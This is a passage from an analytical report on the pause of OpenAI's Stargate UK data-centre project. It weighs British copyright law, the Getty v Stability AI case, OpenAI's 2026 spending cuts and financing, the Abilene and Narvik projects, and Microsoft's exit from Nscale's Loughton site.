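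On 18 March 2026, three weeks before news of the pause, the government said in its report that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option. It left the law unchanged. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard called the report a "pause and reset", which is more accurate than Computer Weekly's description of the new position as one that "barred open access" to copyrighted works, since that suggests a new restriction. OpenAI had not wanted the opt-out, but the broad exception it did want now looked less likely too.

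The government also doubted that an exception would attract much investment. It said developers choose where to train partly on energy costs and available computing power, and could still go to the United States even if Britain changed its law. It concluded that an opt-out exception "may not be decisive" for many of them. These doubts were about training, and they apply even more to a data centre that only runs finished models.

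Ministers have done little since. In August 2026 they replied to a petition by Edward Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a law requiring AI companies to disclose the works they train on. They promised only to look at best practice on disclosure, as part of a wider review. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to a minister to ask who was now in charge of the subject. She noted in the letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take, which left OpenAI without the predictable rules it may have been waiting for.

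### Getty Images v Stability AI

The first British ruling on copyright and AI training came on 4 November 2025, between the announcement of Stargate UK and the pause. The picture agency Getty Images had sued the British company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Getty claimed that Stability had infringed copyright by training the model on Getty's photographs. It dropped that claim after accepting that it had no evidence of training in Britain, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains.

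That left secondary infringement, which Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* describes as aimed at "downstream dealings" with infringing goods. For example, a bookseller who imports pirated books he did not print is liable if he knew or had reason to believe that they were pirated. The rule covers goods made abroad if making them in Britain would have infringed copyright. According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this condition because producing its weights in Britain would have been an infringement.

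The High Court agreed with Getty that a model can count as an "article" under these rules. But it decided that an infringing copy must contain or reproduce the original work, and Getty lost on copyright because it had no evidence that Stable Diffusion did. During training, each picture slightly changes the model's weights, but the model does not normally keep the picture. Briffa's *Practical issues flowing from Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because early versions of the model sometimes reproduced its watermark.

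The judgment was good news for companies in OpenAI's position. The law firm Sidley Austin concluded in *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* that companies that train their models abroad "face little legal threat" in Britain, at least until an appeal.

In December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal, in a ruling also called *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. It found that the appeal had "a real prospect of success" on a point no court had considered before, which is whether a model can be an infringing copy because of the way its developer made it, even if no copies remain inside. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. No appeal judgment appears to have followed by early December.

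OpenAI faces another legal risk, whatever the Court of Appeal decides. A model can memorise a work that appears often enough in its training data. When the music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI in Germany, the Munich Regional Court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. A British court does not have to follow that ruling, but if it accepted similar evidence, it could find that OpenAI's model contains copies, and the defence that worked for Stability would fail.

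### Whether running a model in Britain adds legal risk

The Next Web argued that a British data centre "creates legal jurisdiction" and could expose OpenAI to liabilities that its American sites do not face. This is only partly right, because OpenAI already has an office and many customers in Britain and can hardly avoid British law by keeping its chips in Texas. But a British data centre would change where some of the copying takes place.

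| Activity | On computers in Britain | On computers in the United States, for British users |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on protected works | Needs a licence unless an exception applies | American law applies, including the fair use defence |
| Storing a finished model | Possible secondary infringement, depending on the appeal and on memorisation | Less risk, because the model itself may never enter Britain |
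| Copying web pages to answer a question | Needs a licence unless an exception applies | American law applies to the copies |
| Giving a user an answer that reproduces a protected work | Possible infringement | Possible infringement as well |

The largest difference is in training, which OpenAI did not mention when it described Stargate UK. But companies like to move chips between training and inference as their needs change, and OpenAI would have had much less freedom to do so under British law. That could have made a long lease slightly less attractive, though 8,000 GPUs would have been a small part of OpenAI's capacity.

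The extra risk of storing the model in Britain depends mostly on Getty's appeal. If Getty wins, a rights holder could argue that OpenAI was importing and possessing an infringing copy, and might ask a court to order the model's removal. OpenAI could then be paying for chips it was not allowed to use for their main purpose. The first phase would have cost roughly £180 million a year in chips and electricity, so the loss would be serious even if it was unlikely. This risk is a better argument for caution than any OpenAI made in public. But keeping the model abroad might not remove the risk entirely. World IP Review noted during the trial in June 2025 that a ruling for Getty could restrict companies from offering foreign-trained models to British users.

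When a chatbot searches the web, it may download pages and use their text in its answer. The government holds that copies downloaded in Britain for this purpose need a licence unless an exception applies. OpenAI could probably have avoided this requirement by running searches on computers outside Britain. It wanted the British chips mainly for work in areas such as public services and finance, where customers would often be searching their own records.

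Copyright therefore gave OpenAI a modest reason to prefer other countries, but it is much harder to show that it caused the pause. The law on training did not change between September 2025, when OpenAI announced the project, and April 2026, when it paused it. The law on storing models became slightly more favourable in that time, because Stability won in the High Court. Google also trains its main models abroad and asked for a copyright exception, but it opened its data centre at Waltham Cross under the same law.

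The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones told Computer Weekly that citing regulation was "laughable", because the rest of Europe had similar copyright issues. This goes too far, since the EU has an exception for commercial data mining and Britain does not. But he was probably right that copyright alone would not have stopped the project.

Copyright is a better explanation for why OpenAI mentioned regulation than for why it paused the project. In March the government dropped its preferred option on copyright and said it would consider others. April was therefore a good time for a company that wanted a broad copyright exception to put pressure on ministers, and Bill McCluggage suspected that OpenAI was doing so.

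## OpenAI's spending cuts and turn to coding in 2026

When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, Bloomberg and Semafor pointed to causes largely unrelated to Britain. OpenAI was cutting back on projects while it prepared to go public. Between 6 March and 15 April 2026, news broke that it had dropped an expansion in Texas and a video app, paused the British project and given up a direct lease in Norway.

OpenAI's four withdrawals in six weeks seem to have been more about choosing between projects than saving money. It raised its planned spending on computing that summer, and in August it leased a campus almost 600 times the size of Stargate UK's first phase. Stargate UK was easy to drop because it was small and had no announced customers.

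### Revenue, losses and the $122 billion funding round

OpenAI was growing very fast but losing a lot of money. It took in $13 billion in 2025, more than its own target, but spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Its net loss was even larger than its spending, at about $39 billion, up from $5 billion the year before. The Ukrainian business site Delo.ua, in *Творець ChatGPT вийде на біржу зі збитком у 39 мільярдів доларів*, attributes the jump to a change in the company's valuation, so much of the loss was probably an accounting entry rather than money OpenAI paid out.

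On 31 March 2026, nine days before news of the Stargate UK pause spread, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round that valued the company at $852 billion. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported revenue of $2 billion a month, nearly twice the 2025 rate. It also had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion.

Not all of the $122 billion was certain to arrive. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). But $35 billion of Amazon's money, more than a quarter of the round, depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. The possible listing gave OpenAI a strong reason to care how its commitments would look to new shareholders.

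In November 2025 Altman put those commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a much lower figure of about $600 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The lower figure runs only to 2030, so some of the apparent cut comes from the shorter period. Spread evenly over five years, $600 billion would still be $120 billion a year, five times OpenAI's annualised revenue in March.

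By late April, people were openly asking whether OpenAI's revenue could keep up. *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives* (Estrada, 2026) reported that the company had missed an internal target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. It had passed 900 million by March 2026. The article's headline suggests that at least one prominent analyst, Dan Ives, was not worried.

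OpenAI could still have afforded Stargate UK. The chips and electricity for the first phase would have cost roughly £180 million (about $240 million) a year, or 0.7% of what OpenAI spent in 2025, so dropping the project saved it little. A more plausible financial explanation is that OpenAI was avoiding new long leases of any size, because a company that goes public has to disclose such obligations and investors were already questioning the ones OpenAI had.

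### The Abilene expansion

At OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is constructing eight buildings for Oracle and OpenAI, with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW. Oracle and OpenAI had also discussed leasing another 600 MW next door, but Bloomberg reported on 6 March 2026 that they had dropped the plan. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to negotiations that dragged on over financing and to changes in OpenAI's needs.

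OpenAI described this as a change of location. Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, wrote that the company had considered expanding Abilene but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He said OpenAI had more than half a dozen American sites under development, including one in Wisconsin (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*).

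By another account, OpenAI walked away because the expansion site would not have had power for about a year, which The Information called the "real reason". Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* explains that this delay would have left OpenAI renting outdated chips from the first day. The site was to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but Nvidia was due to ship the next generation, Vera Rubin, in the second half of 2026. By the article's figures, Rubin produces each token (a word or part of a word) at about a tenth of Blackwell's cost.

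Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect". Its rebuttal covered the eight existing buildings and a wider agreement to supply OpenAI with 4.5 GW, but Bloomberg had not reported problems with either. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Oracle did not say whether the expansion lease had been dropped. OpenAI had never signed that lease, so at Abilene, as with Stargate UK, many people thought a deal had been cancelled when it had not yet been made.

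Crusoe soon found another customer for the site, announcing on 27 March that it would build two more buildings at Abilene for Microsoft, with a 900 MW power plant attached. The expansion evidently suited a large technology company that could wait for it or pay for its own power, so OpenAI's reasons for leaving were probably specific to OpenAI.

The problem of chip generations may have affected Britain too. Any chips Nscale could have installed there by the end of March 2026 would have predated Rubin. Once that date passed without a contract, a multi-year lease on those chips became less attractive every month. OpenAI has not given this as a reason. It could also have asked Nscale for Rubin chips and waited, so chip timing explains a delay better than it explains an open-ended pause.

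### Sora and the turn to coding

Sora generates short videos from written descriptions. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close it, six months after launching it as a separate app, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Altman reportedly told staff the same day that ChatGPT would not get video either.

OpenAI gave computing power as its reason for shutting down the Sora app. A spokesperson said in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* that "as we focus and compute demand grows", the Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world to help with robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power.

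Sora was also expensive. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day generating videos for users. At that rate, sixteen days of Sora cost as much as a year of chips and electricity for the first phase of Stargate UK. The estimate may be too high for March, because the app had become less popular by then. But even a fraction of that sum was worth saving, and the financial explanation fits Sora's closure much better than it fits the pause in Britain. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) describes OpenAI as in "a frenzy to turn a profit, or at least lose less money".

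OpenAI gave up some money by closing Sora, because the closure ended a partnership in which Disney had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use on Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI.

According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's processing capacity to a new model, code-named Spud, before it announced Sora's closure. Spud runs coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed training another video model, but OpenAI decided that it would cost too much. Sora was costing OpenAI money and losing to competitors, with its best version ranked only 19th on one public leaderboard by then.

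PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal as describing Sora's closure as one of several steps to refocus on business and coding before a listing that could come as early as the fourth quarter.

OpenAI was growing fastest in coding. Its coding agent, Codex, takes an instruction in ordinary language and writes, runs and corrects software. Codex had more than two million weekly users at the end of March, five times as many as three months earlier. Businesses provided over 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and the company expected business revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of the year. It planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and web browsing in a "superapp".

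Competition made the change more urgent, and Semafor named Anthropic, Google and Meta as the rivals behind it. Anthropic was the most direct threat because it was competing for the same business customers. Video did little to win those customers, and it used chips that could have run Codex.

The effect of the turn to coding on Britain is less clear. A coding agent may work on a task for many minutes, so its user will hardly notice whether the computer is in Texas or on Tyneside, which favours capacity wherever it is cheapest. But banks and public bodies are the business customers most likely to insist on computers in their own country, so a company that wanted more of their business had some reason to keep Stargate UK, even before any of them had signed.

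The chip shortage also complicates the savings explanation, because a company that closes a popular product to free computing power would normally want another 8,000 GPUs. But Nscale had none ready in Britain, so signing in April would have cost OpenAI money for years without easing the shortage in the months when it was worst.

### What became of Stargate Norway

In July 2025, OpenAI, Nscale and Aker announced a Stargate site in Narvik, in the far north of Norway, where hydropower is plentiful and cheap. The project was much larger than the British one. The companies planned 230 MW at first, with 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, and hoped to add another 290 MW.

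OpenAI was no more committed to Stargate Norway than to Stargate UK. In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, the company "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", which does not commit it to becoming one. Altman was warmer, saying that he had always wanted to bring Stargate to Europe if the conditions were right, and that OpenAI thought it had found them in Narvik, with its "clean, affordable energy".

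OpenAI wanted to lease about half of the 230 MW, a source told CNBC, according to Quartz (2026). That would be about 115 MW, nearly seven times the first phase of Stargate UK. After those talks failed, Microsoft agreed to take more capacity there in 2027, according to Nscale's 14 April statement in ArcticToday's *Nscale announces expanded deal with Microsoft in Norway* (2026). Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion to the campus, Bloomberg noted.

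OpenAI did not accept that it had left Norway. "We are moving ahead with our plans in Norway", a spokesperson said in ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, adding that OpenAI would work with Microsoft to get computing power there, as it did elsewhere. Microsoft had no part in the original plan, so this is a large change, though not a complete withdrawal. OpenAI did not say how much Norwegian capacity it would use, and it declined to tell ITPro whether regulation or energy prices had played any role.

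OpenAI has already agreed to buy about $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to an estimate by Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, reported by 杨 (2026) in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Renting through Microsoft is attractive to OpenAI because anything it uses at Narvik could count towards that commitment, whereas a lease with Nscale would have added a new one.

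Nscale may also have preferred Microsoft, because lenders trust a very profitable tenant more than one that spends over two and a half times what it earns. Bloomberg named financing as one cause of the failure at Abilene. The same problem could have arisen in Britain, where Nscale would have needed large loans based on a contract with OpenAI. Nobody involved has said that it did, but if it did, OpenAI's finances were the obstacle even if OpenAI was willing to sign.

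### What Texas and Norway show about the energy explanation

Industrial electricity costs about a quarter as much in the United States as in Britain, and even less in Norway. If high electricity prices stopped Stargate UK, OpenAI should have been keener to sign in the United States and Norway.

| Project | Power supply | Did OpenAI sign? | What OpenAI did instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene expansion | Cheap, but about a year away | No | Put the capacity at other American sites |
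| Narvik | Cheap hydropower | No | Planned to use Norwegian capacity through Microsoft |
| Stargate UK | Expensive | No | Announced no other British capacity |
| Ohio campus, August 2026 | A new power station on the site | Yes, for 20 years | |

Narvik failed despite its cheap power. Nscale was the supplier for both Narvik and Stargate UK, and news of both failures came in the same month, so they probably failed partly for the same reasons. These could include Nscale's terms, the difficulty of borrowing against an OpenAI lease, or OpenAI's reluctance to take on new obligations.

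However, the comparison does not rule out British electricity prices as a factor. OpenAI replaced the capacity it gave up at Abilene and kept a route to computing power in Norway, but it announced no replacement in Britain, where power was most expensive. That is what one would expect if OpenAI was ranking its options and electricity prices had helped to put Britain last.

Britain's low position may have other causes. Nscale already had a campus at Narvik with Microsoft in it, but had not started building at Cobalt Park. Stargate UK was also the smallest of the three projects, so it offered the least to a company short of computing power. The three cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the electricity price.

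Abilene is the weakest of the comparisons. The main problem with power there was when it would arrive, and no account of the decision mentions its price. But it shows that OpenAI cares at least as much about when a site will be ready as about its running cost, which was bad news for a British project that had already missed its only target date.

Katti's account of Abilene could also apply to the other withdrawals, with OpenAI moving its money to better sites. There is good evidence for this in the United States. OpenAI's 4.5 GW agreement with Oracle, which includes sites near Detroit and in Wisconsin, remained in place after the dispute over the expansion. OpenAI also announced in late April that it had passed its 10 GW American goal, which would be odd for a company in serious retreat. This explanation leaves open why the other sites were better, but cheaper power is one of the likelier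 reasons.

### Computing commitments since the pause

Any restraint in the spring was brief. In July 2026 OpenAI was reported to have raised its planned spending on computing by 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, explained the increase as an attempt to give OpenAI's models an edge while companies were competing hard for computing power, and noted that some people thought the investments too large.

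An investor presentation from the same month had an even higher figure, $856 billion, according to Stan. The two totals probably differ in what they include or in the years they cover. OpenAI also lowered its forecast for cash burn to $278 billion. It must have expected much higher revenue, since it planned to spend more on computing while burning less cash.

The largest deal came in August, when OpenAI leased the 10 GW campus in Ohio from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, as SiliconANGLE reported. On 16 November it added a six-year lease on 457 MW of capacity from the cloud company TensorWave, using chips made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). The TensorWave deal is 27 times the size of Stargate UK's first phase. OpenAI was still willing to sign long leases with fairly small suppliers, so neither Nscale's size nor the length of the lease can have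 ruled out Stargate UK by itself.

Saving money does not seem to fully explain why OpenAI paused Stargate UK. If money had been the only obstacle, the company could have gone back to Nscale in the summer, when OpenAI was expanding its plans by at least $150 billion. The whole British project would have cost about £2.8 billion, a small part of that increase. OpenAI does not seem to have gone back, which suggests that it did not find Britain attractive enough even when it could afford the project.

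Moerdler added up the agreements that OpenAI has disclosed and got $614 billion by 2030, well below the planned $750 billion. They include about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, mostly over five to eight years. These amounts add up to more than $614 billion because some of the payments fall after 2030. Moerdler expected yearly spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031.

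OpenAI would pay the full $614 billion only if every contract went to plan. It pays as suppliers deliver the capacity, so delays and cancellations would postpone or reduce the bill. Its agreement with CoreWeave, for instance, has a ceiling of $22.4 billion but no guaranteed minimum. Although a 20-year lease is a much firmer commitment than a promise to explore a project, much of OpenAI's later growth is therefore less certain than the announcements suggest.

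OpenAI also pledged on 5 November to protect local residents by paying the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses that it owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). The pledge may cost OpenAI little, even though it seems more generous than the company's position in April, when it told Britain that it was waiting for a better energy price. The pledge excludes the Ohio campus, which SB Energy will own, and full-price electricity is still much cheaper in America than in Britain.

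### The delayed listing and the search for more money

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 8 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026). A confidential filing lets the American regulator review a company's draft accounts before investors see them. The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI hoped for a valuation of up to $1 trillion and could list as early as September, but the company did not go public that year.

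Three weeks later, OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO to 2027 because Altman was holding out for the full $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). In September, Altman confirmed the delay, saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" in an interview reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). That article's headline rules out the markets as the cause. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) linked the delay to growing worries about AI safety.

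The delay to OpenAI's listing makes it harder to judge how much the listing influenced the decision to pause Stargate UK in April. An autumn listing was then a realistic prospect, which gave OpenAI a reason to avoid awkward new commitments. By September that reason was weaker, yet the project remained paused. However, OpenAI still intended to list, so it still needed to look disciplined.

OpenAI turned to private investors instead. At the end of September it wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). A month later it had cut the target to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.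 The valuation fell to $1.25 trillion, still almost 50% higher than in March.

OpenAI struggled to fill even the smaller round. It had received about $11 billion by early November, and at the start of December it gave investors more time. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, one financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest. Anthropic had meanwhile listed in November and raised more than $100 billion, though its $1.5 trillion valuation was below the $2 trillion it had first expected.

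The size of OpenAI's losses compared with Anthropic's explains some of the reluctance. OpenAI made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $567 million for Anthropic, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). OpenAI's turn to business customers was working. It told the Financial Times that its annualised revenue from them had doubled in the quarter. It forecast total revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027, but was also expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

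OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The British electricity discount for growth zones is due to begin in April 2027. If both dates hold, OpenAI will have its best opportunity yet to reconsider Stargate UK while stock market investors are examining its lease commitments.

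## Loughton: the Nscale project that Microsoft left

In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a data centre that Nscale was planning at Loughton, an Essex town on the north-eastern edge of London. Grid officials had told Nscale not to expect electricity there until the 2030s. Microsoft had committed to the site, whereas OpenAI never committed to Stargate UK, so Loughton shows what can stop a British data centre even after it has a customer.

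### Two projects in one press release

Loughton and Stargate UK were separate projects, although Nscale announced them together on 16 September 2025. Nscale introduced the OpenAI project with the word "Separately", and Computer Weekly noted that the government issued one press release about Nscale's work with OpenAI and another about Microsoft's supercomputer at Loughton. OpenAI had no part in Loughton, which Microsoft wanted for Azure, the cloud service through which it rents computing to other businesses.

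News reports have often confused the Loughton project with larger Microsoft commitments. The £22bn in the headline of BTW Media's *Nscale and Microsoft £22bn AI project delayed to 2027 after redesign* covers Microsoft's whole British programme. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, counts Loughton as part of a $24 billion contract between Nscale and Microsoft. According to Computer Weekly, that contract was signed in October 2025 for 200,000 GPUs in Europe and the United States, in addition to the Loughton agreement. Microsoft could therefore leave Loughton without changing the larger contract.

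Nscale planned to start with 50 MW and 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips, and could later expand to 90 MW. Running continuously at 90 MW, the site would use as much electricity as about 315,000 typical British homes, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). Even the initial 50 MW was about three times what the first phase of Stargate UK would have needed.

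Reports usually put the cost at £2 billion, as in Workplace Journal's *UK’s largest AI data centre planned for Essex, creating 750 jobs*. But Computer Weekly gives about the same amount, $2.5 billion, as Nscale's total planned investment in British data centres up to 2028. At the £92,000 per chip implied by Nvidia's British figures, 23,040 chips would cost about £2.1 billion. So £2 billion is a believable price for Loughton, but it would leave nothing in Nscale's planned investment for its other British sites.

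Nscale expected the project to create 500 construction jobs and 250 permanent ones. The 250 may be optimistic, because it works out to one permanent job for every £8 million invested, three times the rate QTS forecast at Cambois.

### Planning permission and the slipping dates

The site is a four-acre plot on Langston Road where Alandale Scaffolding has its yard. It already had outline planning permission, which accepts a development in principle and leaves some details for later. The council granted this in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre*. The application number ends in "22", which suggests that somebody applied in 2022, two years before Nscale existed. Nscale probably took over another developer's scheme, which would have saved it time.

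The Loughton scheme then grew to need 50% more power than the original proposal, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands*. Nscale had been advertising 50 MW since its first announcement, so the original proposal was probably the one from 2022, at about 33 MW. In 2026 there was a new application under Section 73 of the planning act, which lets a developer change the conditions of an existing permission.

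BTW Media reported that planning officers, residents and the local council objected to the data centre. Councillors in Loughton wanted proof that it would not raise local electricity bills. Their concern had some basis, because network companies recover part of the cost of new cables and substations from all their customers, though one site would add very little to each bill.

The investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to the council that the government strongly supported the data centre, which he described as important to Britain's technology partnership with the United States. The date of the application suggests that he wrote in 2026, after Washington had suspended most of that partnership.

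Loughton Town Council's *Planning Confirmed Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 20 July, describe the developer's Section 73 application as approved. By then the councillors were looking at the archaeology condition, a type of detail that developers normally settle before they dig foundations. So planning had slowed the project but was no longer preventing it.

Nscale originally hoped to finish by the end of 2026. In September 2025 it wrote that the chips would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, yet in March 2026 Computer Weekly still gave the opening date as the last quarter of that year. By April the date was the second quarter of 2027. Eastern Eye said the date moved to 2027 so that Nscale could get Nvidia's latest processors, and BTW Media similarly blamed a redesign for more powerful computing, which could plausibly account for a few months' delay. Data Centre Review thought the 2026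 date had always been ambitious, because British builders were short of skilled workers and the scaffolding company was still using the land.

### The March 2026 investigation

The Guardian drew wide attention to the Loughton site in March 2026, when it reported in an investigation of British AI investments that scaffolders still occupied the yard where Nscale had promised a data centre within the year. The newspaper argued that some of the investment money might not be new and that some of the promised jobs could not be accounted for. According to Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), the Guardian described the data centre industry as "riddled" with "phantom investments".

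The technology department rejected the claims, saying that the AI sector had attracted more than £100 billion of private investment since the government took office and was growing 23 times faster than the economy. These sector-wide figures do not show whether anyone was building at Loughton.

The department also admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments" and that there was no contract for a £1.9 billion investment, although a press release had said one had been signed. Capacity does not name the company behind the £1.9 billion, but it was almost certainly Nscale, because the sum converts to $2.5 billion, the size of Nscale's British plan, and the same article mentions a contract that Nscale had supposedly signed to complete the data centre by 2026.

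The scaffolding yard on the site was good evidence that the opening date was wrong, since nobody was going to clear the land, build a 50 MW data centre and fill it with chips in nine months. It was weak evidence that the investment was not real. A developer waiting for planning approval may well leave the existing business in place, and in March 2026 Loughton had outline permission and a customer, more than Stargate UK ever had. The missing contract is more serious, because ministers had told the public that it existed.

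Patrick Sullivan, who runs the think tank Parliament Street, called for a public inquiry into how the money had been allocated. This seems slightly misdirected, as most of it was private money that companies had not yet spent. Raj Abrol, the chief executive of the AI company Galytix, suggested, more practically, that the government should check progress and hold firms to their promises. At Loughton, the government could usefully have asked Nscale when it would get power.

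### How the grid queue works

A developer who wants power for a data centre applies to a network company for a stated number of megawatts. A site like Loughton would normally connect to the local distribution network, but a request of this size also affects the high-voltage transmission lines that feed that network. Engineers work out whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load on top of what the network companies have already promised to others. If they cannot, the developer receives an offer to connect at a later date, after the companies have built what is missing. Accepting the offer secures a place in the connection queue.

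Britain traditionally ordered the connection queue by date of application. Applying cost little compared with what a connection was worth, and applicants did not need a customer or the money to build. Some developers applied for several sites when they meant to use one. Others hoped to sell land at a higher price once it had a place in the queue. Engineers had to count all these requests as future demand, so a real project could be waiting for upgrades needed mainly for data centres that nobody would build.

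The queue of large electricity users grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW by June 2025. Britain's peak demand is about 45 GW, so much of the queue cannot be real. Part of the growth came from the AI boom and the government's announcement in January 2025 that it wanted many more data centres. Longer waits also add to the queue by giving developers more reason to apply early and in several places.

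Ofgem, the energy regulator, approved a major reform in April 2025. Projects must now show that they are ready, for example by having rights to the land, or lose their place. Power stations and batteries must also fit the government's plan for clean electricity. Data centres do not face this test of need, and a speculator with an option on a field can pass the readiness test fairly easily. In February 2026 Ofgem asked for views on stricter rules for large users, including bigger financial commitments, which would make it expensive to hold a place without intending to build.

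In its policy paper of November 2025, the technology department planned to give growth zones priority for grid capacity that becomes free, support from officials in dealing with the network companies, and more freedom for developers to build their own high-voltage lines and substations. Cobalt Park could benefit because it is in a growth zone, but Loughton is not in one.

It is unclear how much any of this would have helped Loughton. Removing speculators frees capacity only where they were holding it, and a project that is ready to build may still need a substation that has not been built. Nscale called the delay a "London-wide grid issue", which suggests a shortage of capacity in the network around London. In that case, a 50 MW request can wait for years, even though it is a tiny fraction of the 125 GW in the national queue.

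The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the grid could not connect Loughton in time for its planned opening. "Nscale's problem is not really Nscale's. It is Britain's", it wrote, in a passage that also appears in Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026). This describes the grid fairly but understates the responsibility of Nscale, which chose the site, raised its power requirement and advertised opening dates, apparently without a secure connection.

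Microsoft might also have noticed the problem earlier. It said in 2025 that the electricity for its new British data centres was already secured, but a contract with a generator does not help if the local network lacks the capacity to deliver the power.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

By late September 2026 the expected date for power had slipped into the 2030s. The Telegraph reported on 18 October that Microsoft had pulled out, and Microsoft confirmed this the next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026).

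Microsoft has not publicly given a reason for leaving. In a statement to Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, it said that the decision "relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to Nscale. Dina (2026) points out in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* that the Telegraph did not give a reason either. Patrizio's headline is therefore an inference, though a very strong one. Microsoft had agreed to rent GB300 chips from early 2027, but Nscale could no longer power them until several years later, when they would be long out of date, and few tenants would stay on those terms. A general loss of confidence in Nscale is a less likely explanation, because Microsoft's other deals with the company continued.

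Nscale replied that it was still committed to Loughton and was looking at other power sources and other British sites. It has experience of this approach in America. In March 2026, Nscale (2026) announced a campus in West Virginia with its own power supply. It plans to provide Microsoft with up to 1.35 GW there and is working with the engine maker Caterpillar. Loughton would need far less power, but the site is four acres and people in the town had already objected to the data centre. A gas plant there would probably need new permits and might well cause another planning dispute.

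Microsoft's departure left Loughton with no publicly announced customer, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026). The article quoted The Register's estimate that power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s. Construction seems unlikely to start soon unless Nscale finds a new tenant and its own power supply.

### The effect on Nscale's listing

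Microsoft left at a bad time for Nscale. The company had filed in September 2026 to list its shares in New York, and reports put its target valuation at $35 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York*. That was more than double its valuation in March. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 1,252% on a year earlier, according to Holloway's (2026) *Nscale IPO filing reveals $1.02bn loss, 1,252% revenue surge*.

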